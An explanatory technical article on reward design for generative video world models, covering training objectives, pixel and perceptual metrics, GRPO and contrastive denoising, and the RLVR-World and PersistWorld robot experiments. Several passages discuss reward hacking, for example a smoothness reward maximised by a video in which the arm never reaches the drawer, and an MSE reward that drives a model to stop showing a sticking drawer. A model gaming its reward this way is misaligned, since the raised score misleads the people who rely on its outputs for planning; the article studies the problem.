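# Reward design for generative world models: why pixel-level metrics miss what users want, and what has been tried instead

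## How generative world models are trained, scored and rewarded

A generative world model is a machine-learning model that predicts the next states of an environment from past states and actions. In most of the systems discussed here, the states are video frames, so the prediction is a short video. Engineers build these models for games, robotics and autonomous driving, where a predicted video can replace a trial that would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The models learn from recordings, and researchers commonly score them by how closely the generated frames match recorded ones, but users mostly care whether the video shows the right events. Reward design is the search for a numerical score that reflects what users want and that further training can raise.

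### What a world model predicts

Picture a robot arm in front of a closed drawer. Its controller is about to issue commands: reach forward, grip the handle, pull. A world model receives the camera frames so far together with those commands, and it generates the frames that should follow. In symbols, it approximates the probability distribution

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{t-k+1},\dots,s_t,\; a_{t-k+1},\dots,a_t),$$

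where $s$ stands for a frame, $a$ for an action and $k$ for the number of past steps that the model takes into account. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained such models on 87,212 recordings of a Google robot that people steered by remote control through tabletop tasks. Each frame has 256 by 320 pixels, and each action consists of 13 numbers for the movement of arm and base. One version of the model predicts a single frame from the last four frames and actions. Another predicts seven frames from one starting frame and the list of coming actions. For longer films a model takes its own earlier output as input to the later steps, which gives a rollout.

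Video prediction is the older and broader task. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines it as generating the frames that continue a given sequence of context frames, with no mention of actions. Given a picture of a gripper resting on a drawer handle, a pure video predictor has to predict whether the arm will pull. A world model is given the arm's commands, but the outcome is still uncertain because the handle may slip or the drawer may stick. Oprea and colleagues point out that a deterministic model averages several equally likely futures into a blur.

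### What a user may want from the film

Someone who relies on the predicted film of the drawer may want any of the following:

- sharp frames, in which the handle and the fingers of the gripper have clear edges;
- persistent objects, so that a cup on top of the cabinet is still there, and still the same cup, after the arm has passed in front of it;
- action following, so that the drawer opens when the commands pull it and stays shut when the gripper closes on air;
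- physical plausibility, so that the drawer slides along its rails and carries its contents with it;
- long-range consistency, so that the drawer is open exactly as far as before when the camera turns away and comes back;
- usefulness for planning, so that the way of pulling that works best in the film also works best on the real drawer.

A video can have some of these qualities and lack others. If the action is to open a drawer, a crisp, steady video in which the drawer never moves fails on action following, while a slightly soft one that shows the right opening at the right time may serve a planner well. The aims can also conflict. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training (further training of an already trained model), Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that video models often favour static scenes or very small movements, because less motion lowers the risk of visible errors.

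Wu and colleagues used standard image metrics as rewards for their robot model, but concede that these metrics "still fail to fully capture user-intended qualities". They say a better reward would have to include physical rules and temporal consistency.

### Two training objectives

Most current video models learn by one of two routes. On the route that Wu and colleagues took, a video becomes a sequence of tokens, much as text does in a language model. An encoder network turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors and replaces every vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook; the number of that entry is the token. The world model then predicts the tokens of the next frame one at a time, and training raises the log-probability of the tokens that actually occurred:

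$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t}).$$

Here $q$ is the sequence of tokens for past frames and actions, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the recorded next frame, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A recorded token adds −0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

The other route is denoising, the basis of diffusion models. During training, a program mixes random noise into a recorded clip, usually in compressed form. The network receives the noisy clip along with the history and the actions, and learns to recover the clean clip $x_0$. When the network predicts the clean clip directly, the loss is the average of $\lVert \hat{x}_{0,\theta} - x_0 \rVert^2$. A related variant, flow matching, trains the network to predict the direction that leads from noise to data. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise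 and removes it over many steps. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this type that receives six past frames and the planned positions of the robot's hand, and generates five future frames for three cameras at once.

Neither formula mentions objects, physics or the effects of actions. In principle, a model that reproduced the distribution of recordings exactly would still have most of the qualities in the list above, because recorded drawers do not vanish or pass through grippers. Trained models fall short of that, so it matters which errors the objective penalises most. The token sum gives a token for the drawer's handle the same weight as a token for the wall behind it. A drawer that stays shut when it should open alters a small part of the frame and therefore a small part of the loss. The token objective also applies before the decoder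 turns tokens back into a picture. Two wrong tokens that take the same probability away from the recorded one therefore raise the loss equally, even if one decodes to an almost identical patch and the other to rubbish. Li and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between data likelihood and human utility, and observe that pre-trained models drift towards the "average" web video, with its motion blur and static scenes.

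Both objectives also cause problems in rollouts, because training supplies a recorded, error-free history at every step, whereas in use the model has to continue from frames it generated itself. Bardhan and colleagues argue that no amount of such training makes a model robust to its own mistakes, because flawed histories never occur in the training data.

### Five metrics

Researchers compare generated video with real video using a handful of standard scores. Four of them are fidelity metrics, which measure how closely the generated video matches a reference video, the recorded or simulated continuation of the same scene.

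Mean squared error (MSE) is the plainest. For a generated frame $\hat{x}$ and a reference frame $x$ with $N$ pixel values each,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, relative to the square of MAX, the largest possible pixel value. A lower MSE gives a higher PSNR, which is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

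MSE and PSNR can penalize a barely visible brightness error more than a missing object. Suppose that each pixel has one brightness value between 0 and 1, and that a generated frame of 256 by 320 pixels is perfect except that the handle has blended into the drawer's front. The handle covers 200 pixels, and the error at each is 0.5. The MSE is then 200 × 0.25 / 81,920, or about 0.0006, and the PSNR is about 32 decibels. Now take a frame that keeps the handle but is 0.03 too bright everywhere, which a viewer would hardly notice. Its MSE is 0.0009 and its PSNR is about 30.5 decibels, so it scores worse on both metrics than the frame without the handle.

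SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows of the two frames and gives 1 for identical frames. It is less sensitive than MSE to a uniform change in brightness. Like PSNR, it scores each frame separately and needs the matching reference frame.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) replaces raw pixels with the internal activations of a neural network, typically one that learned to classify photographs. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

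$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Both images go through the network. At each position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$'s $H_l \times W_l$ grid, the formula takes the difference between the two normalized feature vectors, scales each feature by a weight $w_l$, and squares the result. It then averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers. A lower score means the images are more alike.

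To test such distances, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. People agreed with each other on only 73.9 per cent of these judgments, which sets the ceiling. Plain squared distance reached 63.2 per cent and SSIM 63.1. Three classification networks reached between 67.0 and 68.9 per cent before any fitting to the judgments, closing roughly a third to a half of the gap to human agreement. This is a real gain, especially for blur, which changes pixel values little but appearance a lot. But the test used small still patches, so it gives no evidence that LPIPS can distinguish a plausible movement from an impossible one.

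The fifth score, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), works on sets of videos. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, pass many real and many generated clips through I3D, a network for recognizing human actions, and fit a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. With means $\mu_R, \mu_G$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_R, \Sigma_G$ for the real and the generated set, the distance is

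$$\mathrm{FVD} = |\mu_R - \mu_G|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right).$$

Because I3D processes whole clips, FVD can detect faults in motion that frame-by-frame metrics miss. FVD rose when the researchers damaged real videos by blurring frames, swapping them or cutting to a different video halfway. It needs no reference for the individual clip, which suits models that generate freely but is a serious limitation for a world model. If a thousand generated drawer films were shuffled so that films of opening drawers went with commands to close them, FVD would not change, because the set of films would be the same. Unterthiner and colleagues point out that including the context frames in each clip lets FVD detect films that do not continue from their context, but the formula does not include actions.

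Later work found further weaknesses. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that FVD responds to the realism of single frames and short movements but is "essentially blind" to content that repeats itself unrealistically over a long clip. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) concludes that FVD's I3D features are insensitive to temporal distortions and do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and that a stable estimate takes impractically many samples. The paper's alternative, JEDi, uses features from a different network and a distance that does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It needed 16 per cent as many samples as FVD and agreed with human ratings 34 per cent better on average. FVD may have looked more sensitive to temporal distortions in 2018 than in later work because the original tests used gross disruptions, such as a jump to another video.

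### From metric to reward

A training loss is the quantity whose gradient changes the model's weights, so it has to be differentiable and cheap enough to compute millions of times. An evaluation metric is a number that researchers compute afterwards, on data that the model did not train on, to find out how good the model is. A reward is a number that a procedure assigns to a finished output of the model and that post-training tries to increase. One formula can fill all three roles. LPIPS serves as a loss in the training of image encoders and as a metric in published comparisons, and Wu and colleagues made it part of a reward by flipping its sign:

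$$R = -\sum_{\tau}\left[L_1(\hat{s}_\tau, s_\tau) + \mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{s}_\tau, s_\tau)\right],$$

with $L_1$ as the absolute pixel difference and the sum running over the predicted frames. The change of role has two effects. Training now judges the film that the model really generates, after decoding, in place of its guess about one token or one noisy clip. The metric also loses some of its worth as evidence, since a higher score may show only that training aimed at that score.

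Wu and colleagues call theirs a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed rule or measurement computes it, with no model trained on human preferences. LPIPS is a borderline case because its weights $w_l$ can come from human judgments of similarity, but it still compares the generated video with a recording. A learned judge is a model trained or prompted to score videos as people would, and it can rate a generated video even when no recording exists for comparison.

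### Three ways in which a reward changes a model

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from work on language models: *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less memory-hungry variant of an older reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimization. The model generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, the reward function scores each one, and each output receives an advantage relative to the group:

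$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose four films of the drawer share the same starting frame and pulling commands, and receive rewards of −0.10, −0.12, −0.14 and −0.24. In the last film the drawer stays shut. The mean reward is −0.15. The deviations from it are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.09, and their squares average 0.0029, so the standard deviation is about 0.054. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.93, +0.56, +0.19 and −1.67. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squares by the group size; dividing by three instead would give advantages of +0.80, +0.48, +0.16 and −1.45. Li and colleagues give a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

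Training then makes the tokens of films with a positive advantage more probable and those of films with a negative advantage less so. For every token it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the new and the old probability and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good film stops earning anything once its probability has risen by a fifth, which keeps single updates small.

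The advantage is purely relative, so if all four drawers had stayed shut, the least bad film would still have received a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the four rewards had differed by a hundredth as much, the advantages would be the same, so an invisible difference in LPIPS can influence training as strongly as the difference between an open and a closed drawer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same bias for questions that a language model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, which prevents division by zero but dampens the effect only for very small spreads. Every token in a film also receives the same advantage, whether it depicts the drawer or the wall.

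GRPO needs the probability of what the model generated, and a diffusion model does not readily supply one for a finished film. Some methods treat each denoising step as a separate decision with its own probability. Contrastive denoising, which Bardhan and colleagues adapted from image generation, does without these probabilities. The model generates several candidate continuations of the same history, and the reward function scores them; normalization turns each score into a weight $r$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The program then adds noise to a candidate $x_0$ and lets two networks predict the clean version: the current model, giving $\hat{x}_\theta$, and a frozen reference copy, giving $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{old}}$. From these it forms two mixtures and a loss:

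$$\hat{x}^{+} = (1-\beta)\,\hat{x}_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta\,\hat{x}_\theta, \qquad \hat{x}^{-} = (1+\beta)\,\hat{x}_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\,\hat{x}_\theta,$$

$$L = r\,\lVert \hat{x}^{+} - x_0 \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert \hat{x}^{-} - x_0 \rVert^2 .$$

If, for a single pixel, $\beta$ is 1, the reference predicts 0 and the candidate's value is 1, then the loss is smallest when the current model predicts $2r - 1$. For a good candidate with $r = 0.9$, that prediction is 0.8, close to the candidate's value. For a middling one with $r = 0.5$, it is 0, the same as the reference. For a bad one with $r = 0.1$, it is −0.8, on the opposite side of the reference from the candidate. The model thus learns to denoise towards its better films and away from its worse ones, using ordinary denoising methods.

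The remaining option is to differentiate the reward. If a neural network computes the reward, calculus gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise it, and backpropagation carries that information through the decoder and the denoising steps to the model's weights. This gives the model far more information than a single score per video. Li and colleagues cite IPRO, a method that keeps a person's face recognizable throughout a video. It backpropagates the score of a face-identity network through the last few denoising steps and adds a penalty for departing from the base model. Using only the last steps reduces computation; Bardhan and colleagues consider backpropagation through the full denoising process prohibitively compute-intensive. The reward also has to be differentiable, which rules out human judgments or a count of how often a real robot opened the drawer.

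All three procedures raise whatever number the designer supplies. Reward hacking occurs when that number goes up but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. For example, a reward for smooth change from frame to frame would be highest for a video in which the arm never reaches the drawer.

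## Why squared error favours a blurred prediction

When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, and the average of several sharp frames is usually a blurred one. More data or a larger network does not remove this blur, because even a perfect predictor would produce it if optimised only for low MSE. The same arithmetic causes a different problem when post-training uses MSE as a reward for a model that can generate many different videos.

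### The mean and the median

Take a single pixel. Given the frames and actions so far, its next value $X$ is uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model has to commit to one number $c$. Writing $X-c$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-c)$ and squaring gives

$$E[(X-c)^2] = E[(X-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-c)\,E[X-\mu] + (\mu-c)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The model cannot change $\sigma^2$, so the expected error is lowest when $c=\mu$, the mean of the pixel's possible values given the history (the conditional mean). MSE scores each pixel separately, so the best frame sets every pixel to its conditional mean, even if no possible future looks like that frame.

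For absolute error the best choice is the median. If $c$ rises by a tiny amount, the error grows for every outcome below $c$ and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it:

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,E|X-c| = P(X<c) - P(X>c).$$

Expected absolute error is lowest when the prediction $c$ is the median, with no more than half of the probability on either side. For a pixel that will be black (0) in 60 per cent of futures and white (1) in 40 per cent, expected squared error is lowest at a grey of 0.4, while expected absolute error is lowest at black.

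### A row with one bright pixel

A row of nine pixels is black except for one white pixel, the glint on the drawer's handle. The glint will be at position 3 if the drawer sticks and at position 7 if it opens, with equal chance. A prediction that puts a white pixel at position 3 has a squared error of 0 if the drawer sticks. If the drawer opens, the error is 2, because the pixels at positions 3 and 7 are both wrong. The expected error is therefore 1. A prediction with grey pixels of 0.5 at both positions has an error of 0.25 at each, or 0.5 in total, whatever the drawer does. An all-black row always has an error of 1. The grey prediction has the lowest expected error of the three, even though it shows an outcome that never occurs.

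Now add a third possible place, position 5, and make all three equally likely.

| Prediction | Squared error, two places | Absolute error, two places | Squared error, three places | Absolute error, three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white pixel at a possible place | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Equal grey at every possible place | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Empty row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the handle could be in any of three places, each pixel is black in at least two thirds of the futures, so its median is black. The prediction with the lowest absolute error is therefore an empty row, which leaves the handle out, whereas squared error favours a blurred handle.

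Squared error can also favour a missing object when the future is certain. If the glint will definitely be at position 3 and the prediction puts it at position 4, the error is 2, twice that of an empty row. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place loses once for the storm it missed and once for the storm it invented. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, compare global weather forecasting with predicting the next frame of a video, and they derive how much contrast a model loses. If the truth has variance 1, and the prediction has standard deviation $\sigma_X$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth, then

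$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma_X^2 + 1 - 2\sigma_X\rho ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma_X=\rho$. A prediction that correlates 0.8 with the truth does best with 80 per cent of the natural contrast.

Subich and colleagues observed this in GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting. While a coarse version was being trained with MSE, the contrast in its forecasts at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres closely tracked their correlation with the real weather. The network smoothed these features early in training, then partly sharpened them as its predictions improved. Small features lose the most contrast because a given displacement is larger relative to their size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that omitting a feature produces a lower squared error than including it once the uncertainty about its position exceeds about half its wavelength. By the fifth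 day of a forecast, that affects features of 500 kilometres and smaller. In a robot video, gripper fingers and thin handles would similarly fade before cabinets do.

### Squared error as a reward for a model that samples

A model that samples can generate a different film each time it runs. Let $\hat X$ be a pixel in its film and $X$ the same pixel in the recording. Given the history, the two are independent, so the expected error splits into three parts:

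$$E[(\hat X - X)^2] = (\hat\mu-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat X) + \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Post-training cannot change $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, the variance of real outcomes. It can raise the reward by bringing the average film closer to the average outcome, which is useful, or by making the films more alike. A perfect sampler, whose films are distributed exactly like real outcomes, has an expected error of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, twice that of a model that always returns the mean. In the row with two possible places, the perfect sampler has an expected error of 1 and the grey pair has an error of 0.5.

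The films need not become blurred. Suppose that the model can draw only sharp pixels and that the real drawer opens in 60 per cent of trials. If the model shows it opening with probability $q$, the expected squared error is

$$2\,[\,0.6(1-q) + 0.4q\,] = 1.2 - 0.4q .$$

The accurate value, $q=0.6$, gives an expected error of 0.96, while $q=1$ gives 0.8, so the reward is highest for a model that never shows the drawer sticking. Every film this model generates is sharp and plausible, so nobody could detect the fault by watching one. A planner that relies on these films gets no warning that the drawer sticks four times in ten. GRPO's penalty for departing from a reference model limits this drift but doesn't reverse it.

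An evaluator can counteract the effect by generating many films and scoring only the one closest to the recording. Out of a hundred random sharp rows, at least one will almost certainly have the glint in the right place, so the sampler's error drops to nearly 0 while the grey pair stays at 0.5. But in a full video, a sample has to match the recording in thousands of places at once, so a hundred samples may not include a close match.

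### Early attempts to sharpen video prediction

The argument about averaging two futures was already familiar a decade ago. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*, used it to explain the blur in their own predictions and tried three remedies. A multi-scale network first predicted a picture of 4 by 4 pixels and then refined it at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, which helped it to handle longer movements. A gradient difference loss compared the steps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In one direction it is

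$$\sum_i \Big|\, |Y_i - Y_{i-1}| - |\hat Y_i - \hat Y_{i-1}| \,\Big|^{\alpha},$$

with $Y$ as the real frame and $\hat Y$ as the predicted one.

Their third remedy was adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones, and the predictor learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator can easily detect a blend of two futures because such blends never occur in real clips, but it would classify either future on its own as real.

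The gradient difference loss does not solve the problem of the bright pixel. With $\alpha=1$, a sharp guess, the grey pair and the empty row all have an expected loss of 2. With $\alpha=2$, the grey pair has an expected loss of 1 and the others still have 2, so the loss again favours averaging. This loss still compares the prediction with one recording, but it compares their edges. The adversarial loss instead checks whether a continuation looks real, without comparing it with the recorded one.

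Mathieu and colleagues trained their networks mostly on sports videos and tested them on 378 clips from UCF101, a collection of human action videos. They measured PSNR only in the moving parts of the frame. The networks received four frames and predicted the next one. To predict a second frame, they used their first prediction as input.

| Method | PSNR, first frame (dB) | PSNR, second frame (dB) |
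|---|---|---|
| Squared error, single scale | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Squared error, multi-scale | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error, multi-scale | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Absolute error + gradient difference | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| Squared error + adversarial | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial + gradient difference | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Copy of the last input frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Pixels shifted along earlier motion | 31.6 | 28.2 |

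The three networks with the new losses had extra training on larger patches, which on its own raised the first-frame score of the gradient difference network from 29.4 to 29.9. Even so, the gains are clear. The networks trained on squared error have the worst PSNR, although PSNR is a rescaled MSE. This does not contradict the proof, which describes the best possible predictor for a given distribution of videos, because the networks in the experiment were small and were tested on a different collection of videos. The results show that another loss can help a limited network learn better, so they are only indirect evidence about averaging.

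The copied-frame baseline matters more for reward design. Over whole frames, copying the last input scored 30.0 decibels, ahead of the best network at 29.6 and the multi-scale network trained on squared error at 20.1. Most of the picture in UCF101 does not move. If these scores had been used as rewards, the degenerate solution of repeating the last frame would have beaten every model in the comparison.

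Three years later, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction*, compared models that sample. Their own model draws a random code at each time step, so it can predict different futures, and adds an adversarial loss to make each future look real. One test used videos of a robot arm pushing objects at random. Given two frames of 64 by 64 pixels, the models had to predict the next ten without knowing the arm's commands. To measure realism, they showed people one real and one generated video and asked which was fake, collecting 1,000 judgments for each method. For PSNR, they instead generated 100 videos of 28 frames for each clip and kept the one with the best score.

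An older model called SV2P, trained on squared error, had the highest PSNR on this test even though its videos were blurry and people readily recognized them as fake. Blur therefore remained an advantage even when only the best of 100 videos was scored. When Lee and colleagues trained versions of their own model with squared and with absolute error, squared error generally gave better PSNR, while absolute error gave better similarity as measured by the features of an image-recognition network.

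The purely adversarial version fooled people most often on the robot videos, but its predictions were much less varied. This is mode collapse, in which different random codes produce nearly the same output. The combined model was less convincing than the adversarial version but more varied. No model was best on all three of realism, variety and accuracy.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

These experiments leave open whether a better metric could reward accuracy and realism at once. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove a limit for image restoration, in which an algorithm reconstructs a picture $X$ from a damaged version $Y$. Distortion is the average difference between the reconstruction $\hat X$ and the original, by any measure $\Delta$. Perceptual quality is the distance $d$ between the distribution of all reconstructions and that of natural images.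 With total variation as the distance, it determines how often an ideal observer could tell real from reconstructed pictures. The best realism available at a distortion of at most $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D ,$$

where a lower value means greater realism. $P(D)$ can only fall or stay level as the permitted distortion increases. If $d$ is convex in its second argument, the curve is convex too, so the last improvements in distortion cost the most realism.

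The theorem applies only when the damaged picture leaves some doubt about the original, because otherwise one reconstruction can be both accurate and realistic. Some measures also preserve the natural distribution in particular cases, but Blau and Michaeli show that none with a unique best reconstruction still does so after every small change in the data. If several reconstructions tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of the optimal methods gets the distribution wrong. This applies to SSIM and distances between neural-network features as well as to MSE, although the conflict between accuracy and realism tends to be milder for measures that capture an image's content.

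Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for enlarging images fourfold and found, as expected, that none combined the lowest distortion with the greatest realism. Methods far from the limit of this tradeoff could still improve on both. The networks of Mathieu and colleagues were probably well short of that limit, which may explain why their new losses raised PSNR and sharpness together.

For squared error, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) still uses as the optimum for image restoration:

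$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2 .$$

$D^*$ is the error of the conditional mean, and $P^*$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of these means and that of real images. For the bright pixel with two equally likely places, $D^*$ and $(P^*)^2$ are both 0.5, so the lowest error possible with perfect realism is 1, twice that of the conditional mean. Perfect realism never requires more than this doubling, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels, and it often requires less. If $X$ and $Y$ are single Gaussian values with a correlation of 0.8 and variance 1, the conditional mean has an error of 0.36, and rescaling it to variance 1 raises the error only to 0.40.

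Realism with so little added error is not enough for a world model. The restored values have the right distribution when pooled, but there is still only one prediction for each history. A world model should produce the right range of outcomes for every combination of history and action. By the variance formula, the error of such a model is exactly twice the minimum, or 0.72 in the Gaussian example. The definition of realism is also too loose. Blau and Michaeli point out that an algorithm could achieve perfect perceptual quality by returning random natural images unrelated to the input. Similarly, FVD does not measure whether a video matches the actions.

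Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further with a loss that penalises too little contrast separately from poor correlation with the truth at every spatial scale. The network can then no longer lower its penalty by fading out features it can't locate. After only 26 GPU-days of this training, GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which it keeps realistic detail, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, and the storms in its forecasts regained their strength. But the model still produces one forecast for each starting state, so it cannot show that a storm may take either of two paths.

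### Where low squared error is the goal

In video compression, viewers don't see the prediction itself. An encoder predicts the next frame from those already sent and transmits the residual, the difference between the real frame and the prediction. The decoder makes the same prediction and adds the residual. A smaller residual needs fewer bits. By the standard formula for Gaussian signals, doubling the residual's variance adds half a bit per value at the same final accuracy. A sharp random guess would therefore need more bits than the blurred mean, because it leaves a larger residual on average.

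Sulun and Tekalp (2020) tested this in *Can Learned Frame-Prediction Compete with Block-Motion Compensation for Video Coding?* They trained a network to predict a frame from the previous eight, once with each of three losses, and built each version into a simple video codec. They then measured each codec's average gain in PSNR over x264, a widely used encoder, at equal bit rate on ten standard test videos. The gain was 1.78 decibels with squared error, 1.52 with absolute error, and only 0.57 with squared error plus an adversarial loss, although that combination gave the sharpest predictions. Absolute error did slightly better than squared error on several videos with more movement. The newer encoder x265 did much better than all three, with a gain of 4.75 decibels.

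The argument applies only to the hidden prediction, not to the decoded video that people watch. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) extends the perception-distortion tradeoff to the decoded video.

MSE is also a sound choice when the future is nearly certain, because the conditional mean is then close to the actual outcome. Oprea and colleagues note that pixel losses give plausible predictions for video games and synthetic scenes. A world model receives the actions, which removes some, but not all, of the uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues supplied the robot's commands, a sampling model without adversarial loss was only slightly more accurate than a deterministic one, which suggests that the commands had removed most of the uncertainty.

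### What sampling models have solved

Denoising models also train on squared error, yet they can produce sharp frames because they average over fewer possibilities at each step. In the bright-pixel row, suppose that the noisy values at positions 3 and 7 are $y_3$ and $y_7$ and that the noise has standard deviation $s$. The best estimate of the clean row gives position 3 a brightness of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_3-y_7)/s^2}}$$

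and position 7 the rest. Let $y_3$ exceed $y_7$ by 0.5. With heavy noise, $s=2$, the estimate is 0.53 against 0.47, nearly the grey pair. With light noise, $s=0.3$, it is 0.996 against 0.004. Generation starts from pure noise, where chance tips the row slightly towards one position, and each later step strengthens that choice. Another run may end at the other position. Weather forecasters use the same method: Subich and colleagues cite GenCast, a diffusion model that turns one starting state and random noise into many distinct forecasts.

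Sampling therefore removes the need to blend futures into one frame, but it does not guarantee that the futures appear in the right proportions or that each is possible. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, some sharp videos showed a robot arm vanishing or an object smearing away, and an adversarial model from earlier work generated two arms where the training videos had only one. When given the robot's commands as input, the combined model scored much lower on all three similarity metrics than the version without adversarial loss. The researchers suspect that the combined model used the commands too little.

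Post-training on a fidelity metric also reintroduces the comparison with a single recording. A sampling model starts out producing varied, sharp films, and a reward based on squared error is higher when that variety disappears. Wu and colleagues rewarded their robot model using absolute error plus LPIPS, for which the simple variance formula doesn't hold. But this reward still compares each film with the one recorded outcome, so a correct film of a drawer sticking loses reward if the recorded drawer happened to open.

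## Rewarding closeness to recorded robot video: RLVR-World and PersistWorld

Rewarding closeness to a recording does the least harm when the robot's commands largely determine what happens next. Two research groups have tried such rewards under roughly those conditions. Wu and colleagues' RLVR-World post-trains a model that predicts tokens, while Bardhan and colleagues' PersistWorld post-trains a diffusion model on its own rollouts. Both groups got videos that were closer to the recordings, and both also checked whether the videos had become more useful for testing robot controllers.

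### Two hundred steps of post-training

The RLVR-World model that predicts seven frames encodes video compactly. One earlier frame, the context frame, takes up 1,280 tokens. Every other frame takes only 80, because the context frame already describes the parts of the scene that don't move, such as the cabinet and the table. Each action consists of 13 numbers, and each number adds one token, which stands for one of 256 ranges of values. A transformer with 138 million parameters, small by current standards, learned to continue these sequences in 450,000 steps of likelihood training.

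Post-training took 200 steps and 40 GPU-hours, compared with about 500 GPU-hours for the transformer's likelihood training. For each starting frame and sequence of actions, the model generated 16 videos as tokens, which a fixed decoder turned into frames. GRPO then favoured the videos with the smallest sum of absolute error and LPIPS. Wu and colleagues tested the resulting model on a held-out 1 per cent of the recordings.

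| Model | Films with repetition | MSE × 100 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM × 100 | LPIPS × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 48.6% | 0.659 | 23.1 | 80.9 | 14.8 |
| Before post-training, repeated films resampled | 0.0% | 0.593 | 23.3 | 81.0 | 14.4 |
| RLVR-World | 9.9% | 0.486 | 24.1 | 82.4 | 13.4 |

MSE fell by 26 per cent and LPIPS by 9 per cent. Another 150,000 steps of training on the old likelihood objective did not achieve the same, bringing LPIPS only to 14.5.

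Nearly half of the original model's videos contained repetition, so the reward might have done little more than fix that one fault. To check, Wu and colleagues resampled from the original model until they got a video without repetition. Resampling lowered MSE by 0.066, or 38 per cent of the 0.173 reduction from training with the reward. It achieved 0.4 of the 1.4-point improvement in LPIPS, or 29 per cent, and only 0.1 of the 1.5-point improvement in SSIM.

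These shares are rough and may overstate the role of repetition, because resampling removed every repeated film while RLVR-World still produced some. They may also understate it, because a film in which the arm moves far too little could pass the filter. The version that predicts a single frame gives cleaner evidence, since it has no sequence of predicted frames to repeat. Its MSE fell from 0.336 to 0.287 and its LPIPS from 13.0 to 12.2, so the reward also improved ordinary predictions.

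### Repeated frames as a learned shortcut

In the recordings, about 20 per cent of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before. Wu and colleagues suspect that likelihood training led the model to copy tokens from the previous frame because this was an easy way to predict many of them, much as language models can fall into repeating a phrase.

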